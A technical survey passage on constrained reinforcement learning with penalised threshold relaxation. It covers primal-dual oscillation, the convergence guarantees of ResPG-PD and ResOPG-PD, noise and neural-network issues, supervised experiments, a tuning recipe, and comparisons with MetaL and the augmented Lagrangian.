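In their 2026 work on last-iterate convergence, Lu and colleagues regularise the multipliers, which adds a term μλ_i to the gradient of the dual function. They prove that the violation of each constraint at the regularised optimum is exactly μλ_i. With μ = 1/(2α), this is the same as the relaxation under a quadratic cost. Regularising the multipliers to stabilise training therefore also loosens the thresholds, and the loosening disappears only as μ goes to zero.

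### Why the iterates circle

The worked example shows how oscillation starts. The policy begins to shift towards B when the multiplier passes 2, but the utility is still below the relaxed threshold, so the multiplier keeps rising. The multiplier begins to fall only when the utility exceeds the threshold. By then it is well above 2, so p keeps increasing and overshoots too.

A two-number game isolates the effect. Suppose that one player chooses x to maximise xy and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps at the same time, then x becomes x + ηy and y becomes y − ηx, and

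(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Every update moves the pair further from the solution. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of 1.64 over 100 updates. A smaller step slows the growth but does not reverse it.

The Lagrangian of a CMDP has the same structure, because it is linear in the multipliers and in the occupancy measure. In the monitoring task with α = 0.1, the equilibrium multipliers are 1 and 0.83. A step at any of the three locations is then worth 1 in the combined reward, ignoring constants, so the agent has no reason to prefer one location to another. S1 becomes the best location if the first multiplier is slightly too high and the worst if it is slightly too low.

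The curvature of the relaxation cost counteracts this, but only if the relaxation keeps up with the multipliers. For a quadratic cost, the relaxation update is

ξ_i ← (1 − 2αη) ξ_i − η λ_i,

so ξ_i is a fading sum of past multipliers, with a memory of about 1/(2αη) updates. With η = 0.2, that is 2.5 updates for α = 1, 12.5 for α = 0.2 and 83 for α = 0.03. When the memory is long, the relaxation reflects what the multipliers were many updates ago and does little to damp the current swing.

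In the one-state example, linearising the three updates around the solution gives the exact damping. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the swings near the solution shrink by 0.9% per update. With α = 0.2, the solution moves to ξ = −5 and p = 0.2, and the swings near it grow by 0.24% per update, so ResPG-PD does not converge. Halving the step size to 0.05 makes it converge, but the swings then shrink by only 0.16% per update.

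The shortcut removes the lag because it sets the relaxation to its best value at every update. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.1, it approaches the solution without circling, and the error shrinks by about 7% per update. In this example, a small α causes trouble only when the relaxation has its own gradient update. In both versions, a very large α can also weaken the damping, because the relaxation then barely responds to the multipliers and the algorithm behaves almost like the ordinary primal-dual method.

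### Adding a prediction step

The second algorithm of Ding and colleagues, the resilient optimistic policy gradient primal-dual method (ResOPG-PD), uses the same three updates but applies them twice per iteration. It keeps two copies of the policy, relaxation and multipliers, a base point and a predicted point. Each iteration works as follows:

1. From the base point, take a step in the update directions computed at the previous predicted point. This gives a new predicted point.
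2. Compute the Q values and utilities at the new predicted point, and from them the update directions there.
3. Go back to the base point and take a step in these new directions. This gives the next base point.

The method is "optimistic" because it treats the previous directions as a good forecast of the next ones. It needs only one policy evaluation per iteration, the same as ResPG-PD, because step 1 of each iteration reuses the directions computed in step 2 of the previous one.

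In the game with payoff xy, the prediction step turns the outward spiral into an inward one because each player responds to the other's predicted next position and so changes direction slightly earlier. With η = 0.1, the distance from the solution falls to about 0.6 times its starting value over 100 updates, whereas simultaneous gradient steps raised it to 1.64 times. In the one-state example with α = 0.2, the same linear calculation gives swings that shrink by 2% per update.

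The published listing for ResOPG-PD has a sign error that makes both multiplier updates maximise an expression they should minimise. The listing for ResPG-PD and the convergence proof for ResOPG-PD both use the correct form.

### A guarantee for the average

For ResPG-PD, Ding and colleagues prove a bound on averages over T iterations. Let (π*, ξ*) solve the joint problem. The average gap in the objective is

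(1/T) Σ_t [V_r(π*) − h(ξ*) − V_r(π_t) + h(ξ_t)],

and the average violation is

Σ_i max(0, (1/T) Σ_t [ξ_{i,t} − V_gi(π_t)]).

Both are at most a constant divided by √T, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. The theorem assumes that some policy and relaxation together satisfy the constraints strictly, which is almost automatic, as shown earlier. It also assumes that the gradient of h changes at a rate of at most L_h, and it sets the step size to 1/√T. It does not require the nominal thresholds to be feasible or h to be strictly convex. Ding and colleagues note that the rate matches that of the method without relaxation and does not depend on the number of states or actions.

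The constants are large and grow with the number of constraints, with (L_h + 1)² and with 1/(1 − γ)². For the monitoring task with α = 0.1, where L_h = 0.2, the last line of the proof bounds the average gap by about 1,500/√T, which takes 2.25 million iterations to fall to 1. The true constant may be larger, since an earlier step of the proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term. This omission does not affect the rate, but the theorem is more useful for establishing the rate than for deciding how long to train.

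Averages can also hide bad policies. The violation formula averages before taking the maximum with zero, so slack in one iteration cancels a shortfall in another. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues criticize all such bounds then known for primal-dual methods for this, noting that they guarantee safety for a final mixture of policies but not during learning.

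Ding and colleagues suggest selecting the best policy from the T iterations, but the bound does not ensure that any single policy is good. Suppose the monitoring task's thresholds were relaxed to 4.15 and 6.62, and the algorithm spent 27% of its iterations on the policy that goes to S1 and stays there and the rest on the one that goes to S2. The average violation would be almost zero, although each policy misses one threshold by more than 0.8. The proof instead supports the mixture, in which the agent picks one of the T iterations at random before it starts and follows that iteration's policy throughout.

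Averaging also works for other primal-dual schemes. Grontas and colleagues used one as a baseline in their benchmarks that solves the MDP completely for the current multipliers before each multiplier update, using step sizes that shrink as 10/(k + 1) at update k. If the CMDP is feasible, the multipliers and the running average of the occupancy measures converge, even if the individual occupancy measures keep jumping.

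### A guarantee for the last policy

A user who wants to deploy one policy, or who needs stable behaviour during training, wants the current policy itself to converge. Ding and colleagues prove that it does so under ResOPG-PD. The squared distance of the policy, relaxation and multipliers from the set of solutions falls as 1/t over t iterations. The policy's part of this distance is measured only in states that the optimal policies visit. The distance therefore falls as 1/√t, and reaching an error of ε in the objective and the constraints takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations.

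The theorem keeps the joint strict feasibility and the bounded change in the gradient of h, and adds four conditions:

- The relaxation cost must be strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive number. The quadratic cost qualifies, but a linear cost does not.
- The agent must have a positive probability of starting in every state. In a large problem this is a demanding condition, and it cannot hold at all if there are infinitely many states.
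- All optimal policies must spend the same discounted time in each state.
- The step size must be below a limit that depends on the problem.

The condition on time can hold when there is more than one optimal policy. The two optimal policies described earlier for the monitoring task with α = 0.1 both spend 3.97 units of time at S0, 2 at S1 and 4.03 at S2. The reward and the two utilities fix these times, so the condition holds. The condition is less plausible on a grid where each area covers several cells, because a robot can collect the same utility by moving between different cells of the same area, which changes the time per state but not the value.

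Relaxation weakens the theoretical convergence rate. ResOPG-PD builds on the optimistic method for ordinary CMDPs, whose error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. The proof of that rate depends on the game's payoff worsening in proportion to the distance from the solution. With a smooth relaxation cost, a small error in ξ worsens the payoff only in proportion to the square of that error, so the same argument gives a rate of 1/t. The slower rate may come from the proof rather than the algorithm, since the error in the one-state example does shrink by a constant factor per iteration near the solution. Ding and colleagues list a tighter analysis as future work.

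The corollary for the last policy is also slightly too strong. It states that the difference between each utility and its relaxed threshold goes to zero. This holds for binding constraints, but under a quadratic cost, a constraint with slack at its nominal threshold keeps that slack. The proof does show that any shortfall below the relaxed thresholds goes to zero.

### Three experiments

Ding and colleagues tested both algorithms on small problems with a discount factor of 0.9, a uniform distribution over starting states and quadratic costs.

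The first was the random CMDP from the feasibility test, with its unattainable threshold of 8. Ding and colleagues drew the rewards uniformly between 0 and 1 and computed the exact optimum of the joint problem with a quadratic program, so they could measure errors directly. They used a step size of 0.2 and costs with α = 0.03, 0.2 and 1. ResOPG-PD converged to the optimal reward, utility and relaxation for all three costs, up to the accuracy of the quadratic program. ResPG-PD also converged for α = 0.2 and 1 but oscillated for α = 0.03. Ding and colleagues attribute its convergence at large α to the strong convexity of the cost, which agrees with the memory lengths calculated above.

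The theorem for ResOPG-PD does not cover this run because the step size is too large. One of the limits on the step size in the proof is 1/(2√(2ι)), where ι is at least the number of actions times the number of constraints, divided by (1 − γ)⁵. With 5 actions and one constraint, ι is at least 500,000, so the step size can be at most 0.0005. The experiment used a step size 400 times larger. The algorithm evidently works with much larger steps than the proof allows, at least on this problem, but a user has to find a workable step size by trial.

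The second experiment was the three-location monitoring task. With α = 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, ResPG-PD often oscillated during training, while ResOPG-PD ended with a nearly optimal policy. In the random CMDP, ResPG-PD had trouble at a smaller α, 0.03, and a much larger step size, so there is no single value of α above which it is safe on every problem. The memory of the relaxation here is 1/(2 × 0.1 × 0.005) = 1,000 updates, and the optimal multipliers leave the agent indifferent between locations, so both causes of circling are present. The runs comparing values of α took 100,000 iterations each, which is a lot for a problem with three states.

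In the third experiment, a robot moves left, right, up or down on a 10 × 10 grid, and stays where it is if a move would take it off the edge. Three circular areas replace S0, S1 and S2, with the same rewards, utilities and thresholds as before. Ding and colleagues compared ResOPG-PD, with α = 0.08 and a step size of 0.05, to the same algorithm without the relaxation update. As mentioned earlier, the robot never monitored S0 without relaxation and balanced all three areas with it. It also earned a higher reward with relaxation.

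Some of that advantage follows from the set-up, because lower thresholds leave more time for S0. The comparison shows that adjusting the thresholds during training can keep the multipliers from outweighing the reward, which was the failure described at the start. It did not include a fixed penalty or a capped multiplier, so it does not show whether ResOPG-PD works better than either. ResPG-PD also relaxed the thresholds on the grid, with a smaller step size of 0.01 and 5,000 iterations instead of 2,000.

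### Small problems and exact values

These results concern problems with a finite number of states and a policy stored as a table of probabilities. Both algorithms also assume exact Q values for every state and action, and exact utilities for the current policy. With a known model and 100 states, a program can calculate these values by solving linear equations. An agent that learns from experience has only noisy estimates, and neither theorem covers the effect of this noise on the relaxation or the multipliers. Ding and colleagues leave sample-based algorithms and function approximation, such as neural-network policies, to future work.

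The experimental evidence is narrow too. The random CMDP came from a single fixed seed, so ResPG-PD may not oscillate at the same values of α on another draw. The monitoring tasks have deterministic moves and start from fixed initial values, so repeating a run with exact updates would give the same curves. These tasks test whether the algorithms find a known or recognisable answer. ResOPG-PD did so in all three cases, but this is little evidence of how often it would succeed across a wider range of CMDPs.

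## Relaxation with neural networks and sampled data

A policy stored as a table works for a grid of 100 cells, but not for a language model or a robot with continuous joint angles. These problems need a neural network as the policy, and the agent must estimate rewards and utilities from experience instead of computing them from a known model. The joint problem over policy and relaxation stays the same, but the convergence theorems for the tabular algorithms no longer apply, and errors in the estimates can shift the thresholds.

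### Noise and bias in the violation

Each multiplier update needs the policy's current utility. The usual estimate is the average total discounted utility over several episodes. If the totals have a standard deviation of 10 across episodes, an average over 25 episodes has a standard error of 2.

A quadratic cost smooths out some of this noise. Dividing the shortcut update for the multipliers by 2α gives an update for the amount of loosening, x_i = λ_i/(2α):

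x_i ← (1 − w) x_i + w (b_i − V̂_i), where w = η/(2α)

and V̂_i is the estimated utility. Apart from clipping at zero, the relaxation is a running average of the shortfalls over roughly the last 1/w updates. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, w is 0.05. A standard error of 2 in each estimate then makes the relaxation fluctuate by about 0.32, if the policy itself stays still. A smaller step reduces the fluctuation further but slows the response to real changes.

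Clipping the multiplier at zero biases it upward. Suppose a constraint has a true slack of 0.5 and the estimate of that slack has a standard error of 2. About 40% of the estimates will then show a violation. Each of these can raise the multiplier from zero, but estimates that show slack cannot push it below zero. The multiplier therefore stays positive on average, and the algorithm reports an unnecessary relaxation. Using more episodes per update reduces this bias.

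Other biases do not shrink with more data. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns a utility of 1 at every step has a value of 100, but an episode cut off after 200 steps gives an estimate of only 86.6. A threshold of 90 would then look infeasible, and the algorithm would loosen it unnecessarily. For a cost with an upper limit, the same cut-off can make a violated constraint look satisfied. Old data can also bias the estimate because it comes from earlier policies. The safest basis for the multiplier updates is fresh episodes that are long enough for discounting to make the remaining steps negligible.

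### Learning values while the multipliers move

Most deep reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate the Q values that guide the policy. The policy here maximises the combined reward r + Σ_i λ_i u_i, which changes with every multiplier update. If a policy has a utility of 50 and the corresponding multiplier rises from 1 to 1.5, the combined value rises by 25 although the agent behaves as before. A critic trained on the combined reward therefore has to relearn its estimates after every update.

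A separate critic for the reward and for each utility avoids the problem. For any fixed policy,

Q(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) + Σ_i λ_i Q_i(s, a),

so new multipliers only change the weights in the sum. The critics still have to keep up with the policy, but not with the multipliers. Nor does the relaxation make their task harder, because shifting a threshold adds a constant that does not affect which action is best.

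The multipliers also magnify the critics' errors. If every critic can be wrong by 0.1 and a single multiplier has reached 1,000, as in the earlier infeasible example, the error in the sum can reach 100, which is also the largest possible reward value for γ = 0.99. With a multiplier of 2, the error is at most 0.3. Relaxation keeps the multipliers finite, which indirectly limits the effect of the critics' errors.

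### Separate learning rates

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) handles constraints with fixed thresholds in deep reinforcement learning by adding the constraint to the reward as a penalty and updating the algorithm's components at different speeds. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, the algorithm converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint, and tests it on a toy problem and six robotics tasks. An infeasible problem has no such policy, but an algorithm for it can still use different speeds. The critics should learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest, so that each component has a nearly fixed target.

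The relaxation needs a speed of its own. In their 2023 algorithm for supervised learning, Hounie and colleagues give the model, the relaxation and the multipliers separate step sizes, and take several gradient steps on the model before each update of the other two. For a quadratic cost, there is a natural choice for the relaxation. A step size of 1/(2α) turns its gradient update into

ξ_i ← ξ_i + (−2αξ_i − λ_i)/(2α) = −λ_i/(2α),

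which is the best relaxation for the current multipliers. The relaxation should thus move as fast as possible, since any lag weakens its damping effect.

The multiplier's step size is harder to choose. In *Every Sample Counts*, a 2026 paper on language models, Hounie and colleagues tested several values on a passage-ranking task with fixed thresholds. They measured quality by the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. With an ordinary Lagrangian, the score fell from 0.711 at a step size of 1 to 0.488 at 0.001. With an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty on violations, it stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The penalty acts on a violation at once, so enforcement depends less on how quickly the multiplier grows.

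### What a limited network costs

A neural network cannot represent every policy, and the average of two occupancy measures it can produce may belong to a policy it cannot represent. The best reward the network can attain may therefore not be concave in the relaxation, so strong duality can fail. Relaxing the constraints makes it possible to bound the resulting duality gap, even when the nominal constraints are infeasible.

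Suppose that for every policy there is a setting of the network whose reward and utilities are all within ε of that policy's. Take the exact solution of the joint problem, replace its policy by the network's approximation and loosen each threshold by a further ε. The result is feasible. Its reward is lower by at most ε, and under a quadratic cost the extra loosening costs

α Σ_i [(x_i + ε)² − x_i²] = ε Σ_i λ_i + mαε²,

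because λ_i = 2αx_i at the solution. The network's best objective is therefore within

ε + ε Σ_i λ_i + mαε²

of the exact optimum. The optimal dual value lies between these two numbers. It cannot be below what the network attains, and restricting the set of policies cannot raise it above the exact optimum. The same expression therefore bounds the duality gap. For the monitoring task with α = 0.1, where the multipliers sum to 1.83, an approximation error of 0.1 gives a gap of at most 0.29.

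The supervised theory has the same structure. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* restates a bound from the 2023 work. Approximation error enters this bound through the cost of relaxing the constraints slightly more, and sampling error adds another term. Unlike the corresponding bound for fixed thresholds, this bound does not require the nominal constraints to be feasible.

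*Every Sample Counts* contains a stronger duality result for the augmented Lagrangian. Hounie and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero on the training sample if the network's parameters stay in a closed, bounded set and the losses are continuous and bounded. They do not assume convexity in the parameters, nor do they need to assume feasibility, since enough slack makes every parameter setting feasible. The weight on the quadratic penalty must be large enough, but the theorem gives no minimum value. In their ranking task with fixed thresholds, varying the weight from 1 to 1,000 made little difference.

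These results concern optimal values, which training may not find. According to the forecasting paper, even a small duality gap does not in general guarantee that the trained model is nearly optimal or nearly feasible. Uniqueness also fails for networks, so runs with different random seeds may end with different thresholds.

Poor training is a more serious problem, because relaxation can hide it. The running average above follows the current policy's shortfall, whatever the cause. Suppose the threshold is 60 and a utility of 58 is attainable, but the network gets stuck at 45. The relaxation will settle at 15, and the policy will meet its relaxed threshold exactly. With a fixed threshold, the violation would have been visible. A large relaxation is therefore evidence that the learner had trouble meeting the constraint, but it does not establish that the constraint is infeasible.

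### Experiments in supervised learning

Three studies have tested penalized constraint relaxation on neural networks trained by supervised learning. In that setting, the model's predictions don't affect its data, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's data change with its policy. The studies test the relaxation mechanism at scale, but without critics or exploration.

Besides the federated-learning experiments described earlier, the 2023 work of Hounie and colleagues covered image classification, where the requirements concerned performance on transformed images, such as rotated ones. A designer may know that some tolerance to rotation is useful without knowing how much, so these thresholds are the kind of guesses relaxation is meant for.

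**Forecasting.** The 2024 study trained models to predict up to 720 future values of a time series. It limited the mean squared error separately at each predicted step and penalized relaxations in proportion to the sum of their squares. The experiments covered 288 combinations of eight architectures, nine datasets and four forecast lengths. Constraints with fixed rather than relaxed thresholds reduced the average error by 4.47% and its spread across steps by 3.47%, on average, compared with ordinary training. The comparison was not quite even because ordinary training could stop early, while the constrained models always trained for ten epochs.

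The evidence on relaxation consists of individual cases. On exchange-rate data with 720 steps, the Autoformer architecture violated its fixed thresholds from step 341 onwards while the multipliers grew. With relaxation, the multipliers were smaller, the model met the loosened limits in training, and a peak in the test error around step 150 shrank. According to *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, the iTransformer architecture had its lowest error with relaxation in almost every setting on three datasets. For FiLM, a third architecture, relaxation gave the most even errors but could raise their average. On one dataset with 96 steps, FiLM's error was 0.468 with ordinary training, 0.459 with fixed thresholds and 0.514 with relaxed ones.

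**Fine-tuning language models.** *Every Sample Counts* averages its quadratic cost over the training examples. In the safety task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model had to give a refusal high probability on each harmful prompt and low probability on each harmless one, while staying close to a helpful reference model. The main baseline instead constrained the averages over prompts. The length-adjusted win rate in the table is how often GPT-5.1, used as a judge, preferred the model's answers to harmless instructions over the original model's.

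| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Responses rated harmless | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| Average constraint, loose | 39.7% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Average constraint, medium | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% |
| Average constraint, strict | 100.0% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Every sample, fixed thresholds | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| Every sample, relaxed, α = 20 | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
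| Every sample, relaxed, α = 10 | 49.3% | 61.2% | 48.4% |
| Every sample, relaxed, α = 5 | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |

Fixed thresholds on every sample did much better than the strict average constraint, with almost the same refusal rate and a higher win rate. Relaxation then recovered up to 4.9 points of win rate but lowered the refusal rate by 78.8 points. The fixed thresholds had already produced almost complete refusal, so relaxation loosened a requirement that the model could largely meet.

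The results were more favourable to relaxation when the constraint concerned quality. In the ranking task, the correct passage had to outscore each of nine others by a fixed margin, and the objective favoured short passages. When the top three passages averaged about 53 tokens, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.646 with relaxation and 0.571 with a fixed penalty. At about 56 tokens, it was 0.678 with relaxation and 0.638 with an average constraint. In a third task, small models had to decide when to call an external tool. Over three random seeds, relaxation raised accuracy from 79.5% to 80.0% for one model and from 83.7% to 84.1% for another.

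Anyone implementing the method should know about a slip in its published multiplier update. Write α for the cost coefficient (β in the paper), κ for the weight on the quadratic penalty (α in the paper), and v_i for the amount by which example i violates its nominal threshold. For a violated constraint, the proof leads to

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η (αv_i − λ_i/2)/(α + κ)),

which settles at the equilibrium λ_i = 2αv_i. The printed update has λ_i/(2α) in place of λ_i/2, so it settles at 2α²v_i, ten times too high for α = 10. If the experiments used the printed form, the stated coefficients understate the cost of relaxation in some runs. In the ranking task, where κ was 1, a stated α of 10 would have acted like about 92.

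On one safety dataset in this study, the constraints changed the model's behaviour on the training prompts but hardly at all on new ones. On a preference dataset, the constrained model ranked 5% more training pairs correctly than a standard method did, but no more test pairs. A reinforcement learning policy that satisfies a learned safety score in a simulator can fail in the same two ways, because new situations differ from the simulated ones or because the score is a poor measure of safety.

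With one relaxation per example, the number of relaxations grows with the dataset. The multipliers in *Every Sample Counts* still take up little memory, because training needs only those for the current batch. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) instead trains a network to output the slack, for constraints that must hold over a continuous range of inputs. Most CMDPs have only a few constraints and need neither technique, but a slack network might suit an agent that serves many users with different thresholds.

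### Learned policies

The 2022 work on resilient radio policies, mentioned earlier for its effect on fairness, trains a graph neural network to manage radio resources with relaxed thresholds. A penalty on the slack, rather than a heuristic schedule, determines how much the thresholds are relaxed. But the training is unsupervised and does not have to learn the long-term effects of actions through a critic.

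None of the experiments described so far uses deep reinforcement learning to solve a CMDP whose thresholds can be relaxed for a penalty. Ding and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to small tabular problems, and the experiments with neural networks used other kinds of training. Combining the two is plausible because the relaxation adds little to an ordinary primal-dual method, but these experiments do not establish how reliably the combination works.

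### A practical recipe

The following procedure combines the calculations above with the choices that worked in the supervised studies. Its numbers are starting points for tuning.

1. **Run two pilots.** Train one policy on reward alone and another on the utilities alone. With several constraints, use the weighted utility from the feasibility test. The pilots show the range of each quantity and provide initial critics.
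2. **Set the cost.** Choose a relaxation x that would be acceptable, and estimate the price of utility from the pilots. If they earn rewards of 80 and 20 with utilities of 30 and 50, a unit of utility costs about 3 units of reward. For x = 5, this suggests α = 3/(2 × 5) = 0.3. The price is only an average over the whole range, so try values of α several times higher and lower.
3. **Protect the hard constraints.** Keep their thresholds fixed and cap the relaxation of the others.
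4. **Train separate critics** for the reward and for each utility. Divide the combined Q values by 1 + Σ_i λ_i before updating the policy, so that the size of its updates does not grow with the multipliers.
5. **Update the multipliers slowly.** Use the shortcut for quadratic costs with w = η/(2α) at about 0.02, which averages over 50 updates. For α = 0.3, this gives η = 0.012. Make about ten policy updates for each multiplier update, and estimate the utilities from at least 20 fresh episodes.
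6. **Start the multipliers at zero,** or at a small positive value if early violations are costly. The forecasting study found that starting at 1 with a step size of 0.01 worked best, but these values depend on the units of the losses. The safety task used a step size of 1.
7. **Repeat with several random seeds** and continue until the reward, the utilities and the relaxations have all levelled off.

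At every multiplier update, log the reward, the relaxation cost, each utility with its standard error, each relaxed threshold and each multiplier. Log the critics' errors as well, by comparing their predictions with the returns from fresh episodes. If the relaxation has its own gradient update, also log the marginal cost 2αx_i, which should match the multiplier. The most common problems leave recognisable traces:

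| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| A multiplier rises steadily without levelling off | The relaxation has reached its cap, or the code compares utilities with the nominal threshold and omits the shrinkage | Check the cap and the update rule |
| Utility and multiplier swing in long waves | The multiplier moves too fast for the policy | Reduce η or make more policy updates |
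| The multiplier and 2αx_i differ for long periods | The relaxation lags behind | Set x_i = λ_i/(2α) directly |
| A constraint with slack keeps a positive multiplier | Noise combined with clipping at zero | Use more episodes per update |
| The relaxation is far larger than the utility-only pilot suggests is necessary | Poor training or a low relaxation cost | Train longer at the same α, then raise α |

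## Other responses to constraints that cannot be met

Penalising relaxation is one of several ways to train an agent whose constraints conflict. The alternatives differ in what they maximise and what the user must supply, and they can produce very different policies on an infeasible problem. The table compares some of them on the monitoring task, where the nominal thresholds are 7 and 9. The figures are hand calculations from the task's definition, not training results.

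| Response | First utility | Second utility | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights below 0.83 | 0.33 | 5.71 | 4.91 |
| Equal fixed weights above 0.83 | 0.33 | 10.84 | 0.63 |
| Smallest total violation | 4.15 | 6.62 | 0.33 |
| Strict priority for the first constraint | 7.00 | 3.11 | 0.41 |
| Strict priority for the second constraint | 2.04 | 9.00 | 0.46 |
| Quadratic relaxation cost, α = 0.1 | 2.00 | 4.83 | 3.97 |

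### Fixed penalties

The simplest response is to drop the thresholds and add each utility to the reward with a fixed weight. This gives an ordinary MDP, but the user has to supply the weights, and small changes in them can have large effects. In the monitoring task, raising both weights from just below 0.83 to just above it cuts the reward from 4.91 to 0.63. No pair of equal weights makes the agent spend a useful amount of time at S1.

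Using the optimal multipliers as the weights would not help either, as the three-location problem showed. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call this idea the scalarization fallacy. They note an exception for thresholds close to the highest or lowest attainable value. One quantity then dominates, and a fixed weighting comes close to the right policy. The exact penalties described earlier avoid part of the problem, because they stop rewarding utility beyond the threshold.

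### MetaL: learning how fast the multiplier moves

MetaL, the method of Calian and colleagues, keeps an adjustable multiplier but also learns its step size. It extends D4PG, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous control that trains a deterministic policy and a critic on stored experience. The constraint is a ceiling c̄ on the average violation C per episode. Each iteration has three steps:

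1. Update the multiplier by λ ← max(0, λ + ηe^φ(C − c̄)), where η is a fixed base rate and φ is a learned number.
2. Draw a batch of stored transitions and split it in two. Train the critic and the policy on the first part, using the reward r − λc, where c is the penalty for a violation at that step.
3. Measure the critic's squared prediction error on the second part, and change φ in the direction that reduces it.

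The third step uses a meta-gradient, the derivative of one training loss with respect to a setting that controls another part of training. Here φ affects λ, and λ affects both the critic's update and the target that it tries to predict. Leaving out positive constants and a correction for the critic's own update, which matters little when the critic takes small steps, the derivation gives

change in φ ∝ δ · c · e^φ · (C − c̄),

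where δ is the critic's target minus its prediction. When the agent exceeds the ceiling and δ is positive, a larger multiplier would have brought the target closer to the prediction, so φ rises. When δ is negative, φ falls. Nothing in this rule weighs reward against violation. It only makes the critic's job easier.

Calian and colleagues examined the effect on cartpole, a task in which a cart must swing up a pole. They set the ceiling at 0.115. In a version where the agent could meet the constraint, φ rose while violations were frequent, and the effective step size fell once the average violation approached the ceiling. In a version where the agent could not meet it, φ fell, the step size shrank almost to zero and the multiplier settled.

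The formula suggests an explanation. A steadily rising multiplier lowers the combined reward, so a critic trained on earlier multipliers overestimates the return and δ tends to be negative. If δ and the violation both stayed constant, the step size after t updates would be roughly proportional to 1/t, and the multiplier would grow with the logarithm of t. The multiplier would then grow by about a third between 1,000 and 10,000 updates, while an ordinary multiplier would grow tenfold.

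On an infeasible problem, MetaL therefore ends up close to a fixed penalty whose coefficient depends on when the multiplier slowed down. The user does not have to choose this coefficient, but has no direct way to correct it if the trade-off is wrong.

### How MetaL scored

The main tests used four simulated domains: cartpole, and a walker, a quadruped and a humanoid that had to learn to walk. The constraints concerned the pole's motion near balance or the speeds and angles of joints. In each domain, Calian and colleagues tried three values of the ceiling and four of a safety coefficient, which makes violations more frequent as it decreases. The resulting 48 tasks ranged from solvable to impossible for any policy to perform within the constraint. Training lasted 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with eight random seeds.

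The baselines were D4PG without constraints, D4PG with an ordinary multiplier (RC-D4PG), and four fixed penalties. The maximum return was 1,000. "Overshoot" in the table is how far the average violation exceeded the ceiling, and the score is the return minus 1,000 times the overshoot.

| Method | Return | Overshoot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
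| Fixed penalty, 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| Fixed penalty, 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |
| Fixed penalty, 10 | 385 | 0.18 | 209 |
| Fixed penalty, 100 | 315 | 0.20 | 119 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |

MetaL kept almost all of the unconstrained return and halved the overshoot. The ordinary multiplier reduced violations further but lost nearly 30% of the return, as one would expect when some constraints cannot be met. On the easiest version of each domain, with the highest safety coefficient and the loosest ceiling, MetaL performed about as well as the ordinary multiplier.

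MetaL scores higher than the ordinary multiplier only if the weight on overshoot is below about 3,700. The score uses a weight of 1,000, which counts one unit of overshoot as much as full return. That is reasonable for soft constraints but would be too lenient for many safety limits.

MetaL's advantage over the best fixed penalty, 0.1, is also uneven. It was 125 points on the humanoid but less than 10 on each of the other domains, so the humanoid accounts for 86% of the average difference. A penalty of 1 scored slightly higher than MetaL on the quadruped (837 against 828) and the walker (851 against 843), but far lower on cartpole (163 against 853). There is therefore good reason to try MetaL when one setting is needed for many tasks, though tuning a fixed penalty for each task may work as well.

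MetaL still needs some tuning. Calian and colleagues found it sensitive to the multiplier's initial step size, though it scored above the ordinary method at every value they tried. They also tested MeSh, in which a network learns to rescale the penalty and add an offset to the reward, but MeSh did not outperform MetaL.

### Work after MetaL

*ReLOAD* reports an instability that average scores can hide. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker under various limits on its height. Averaged over seeds, learning looked stable, but in a single run the agent alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. The MetaL scores are averages over seeds and over the last 100 episodes, so they cannot show whether MetaL's policies alternated in this way.

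Moskovitz and colleagues describe MetaL as one of the methods that stabilise only the multiplier. Their method, ReLOAD, applies a prediction step, similar to the one in ResOPG-PD, to both the policy and the multiplier. They prove that for some problems, applying this step to only one of the two does not make the last iterate converge. This is a reason to doubt that controlling the multiplier alone is enough, but the result concerns prediction steps, so it does not prove that MetaL fails. ReLOAD does not replace relaxation either, because its convergence theorem assumes that the Lagrangian has an equilibrium, and the Lagrangian of an infeasible CMDP has none.

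*Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents MALM, a method that learns from demonstrations under cost limits. MALM uses the meta-gradient to update the multiplier itself, while MetaL uses it to update only the step size. Like MetaL, MALM aims for a better balance between reward and constraint, and does not require the user to specify the penalty for a violation.

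### Minimising the violation first

A user may not want to trade utility for reward at all. If the thresholds are out of reach, the agent should miss them by as little as possible, and reward should matter only in choosing among policies that do equally well on this count. The augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a quadratic penalty to the usual multipliers, solves this problem. With a penalty weight κ, each iteration finds the policy that maximises

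V_r(π) − Σ_i max(0, λ_i + κ(b_i − V_i(π)))² / (2κ)

and then sets λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + κ(b_i − V_i(π))).

In the one-state example from the section on training, choosing action B with probability p gives a reward of 10(1 − p) and a utility of 5p, and the threshold is 6. With κ = 1 and λ starting at 0, the first iteration gives p = 0.8, a utility of 4 and a new multiplier of 2. The second gives p = 1, a utility of 5 and a multiplier of 3. After that, the policy stays at p = 1 and the multiplier rises by 1 at every iteration.

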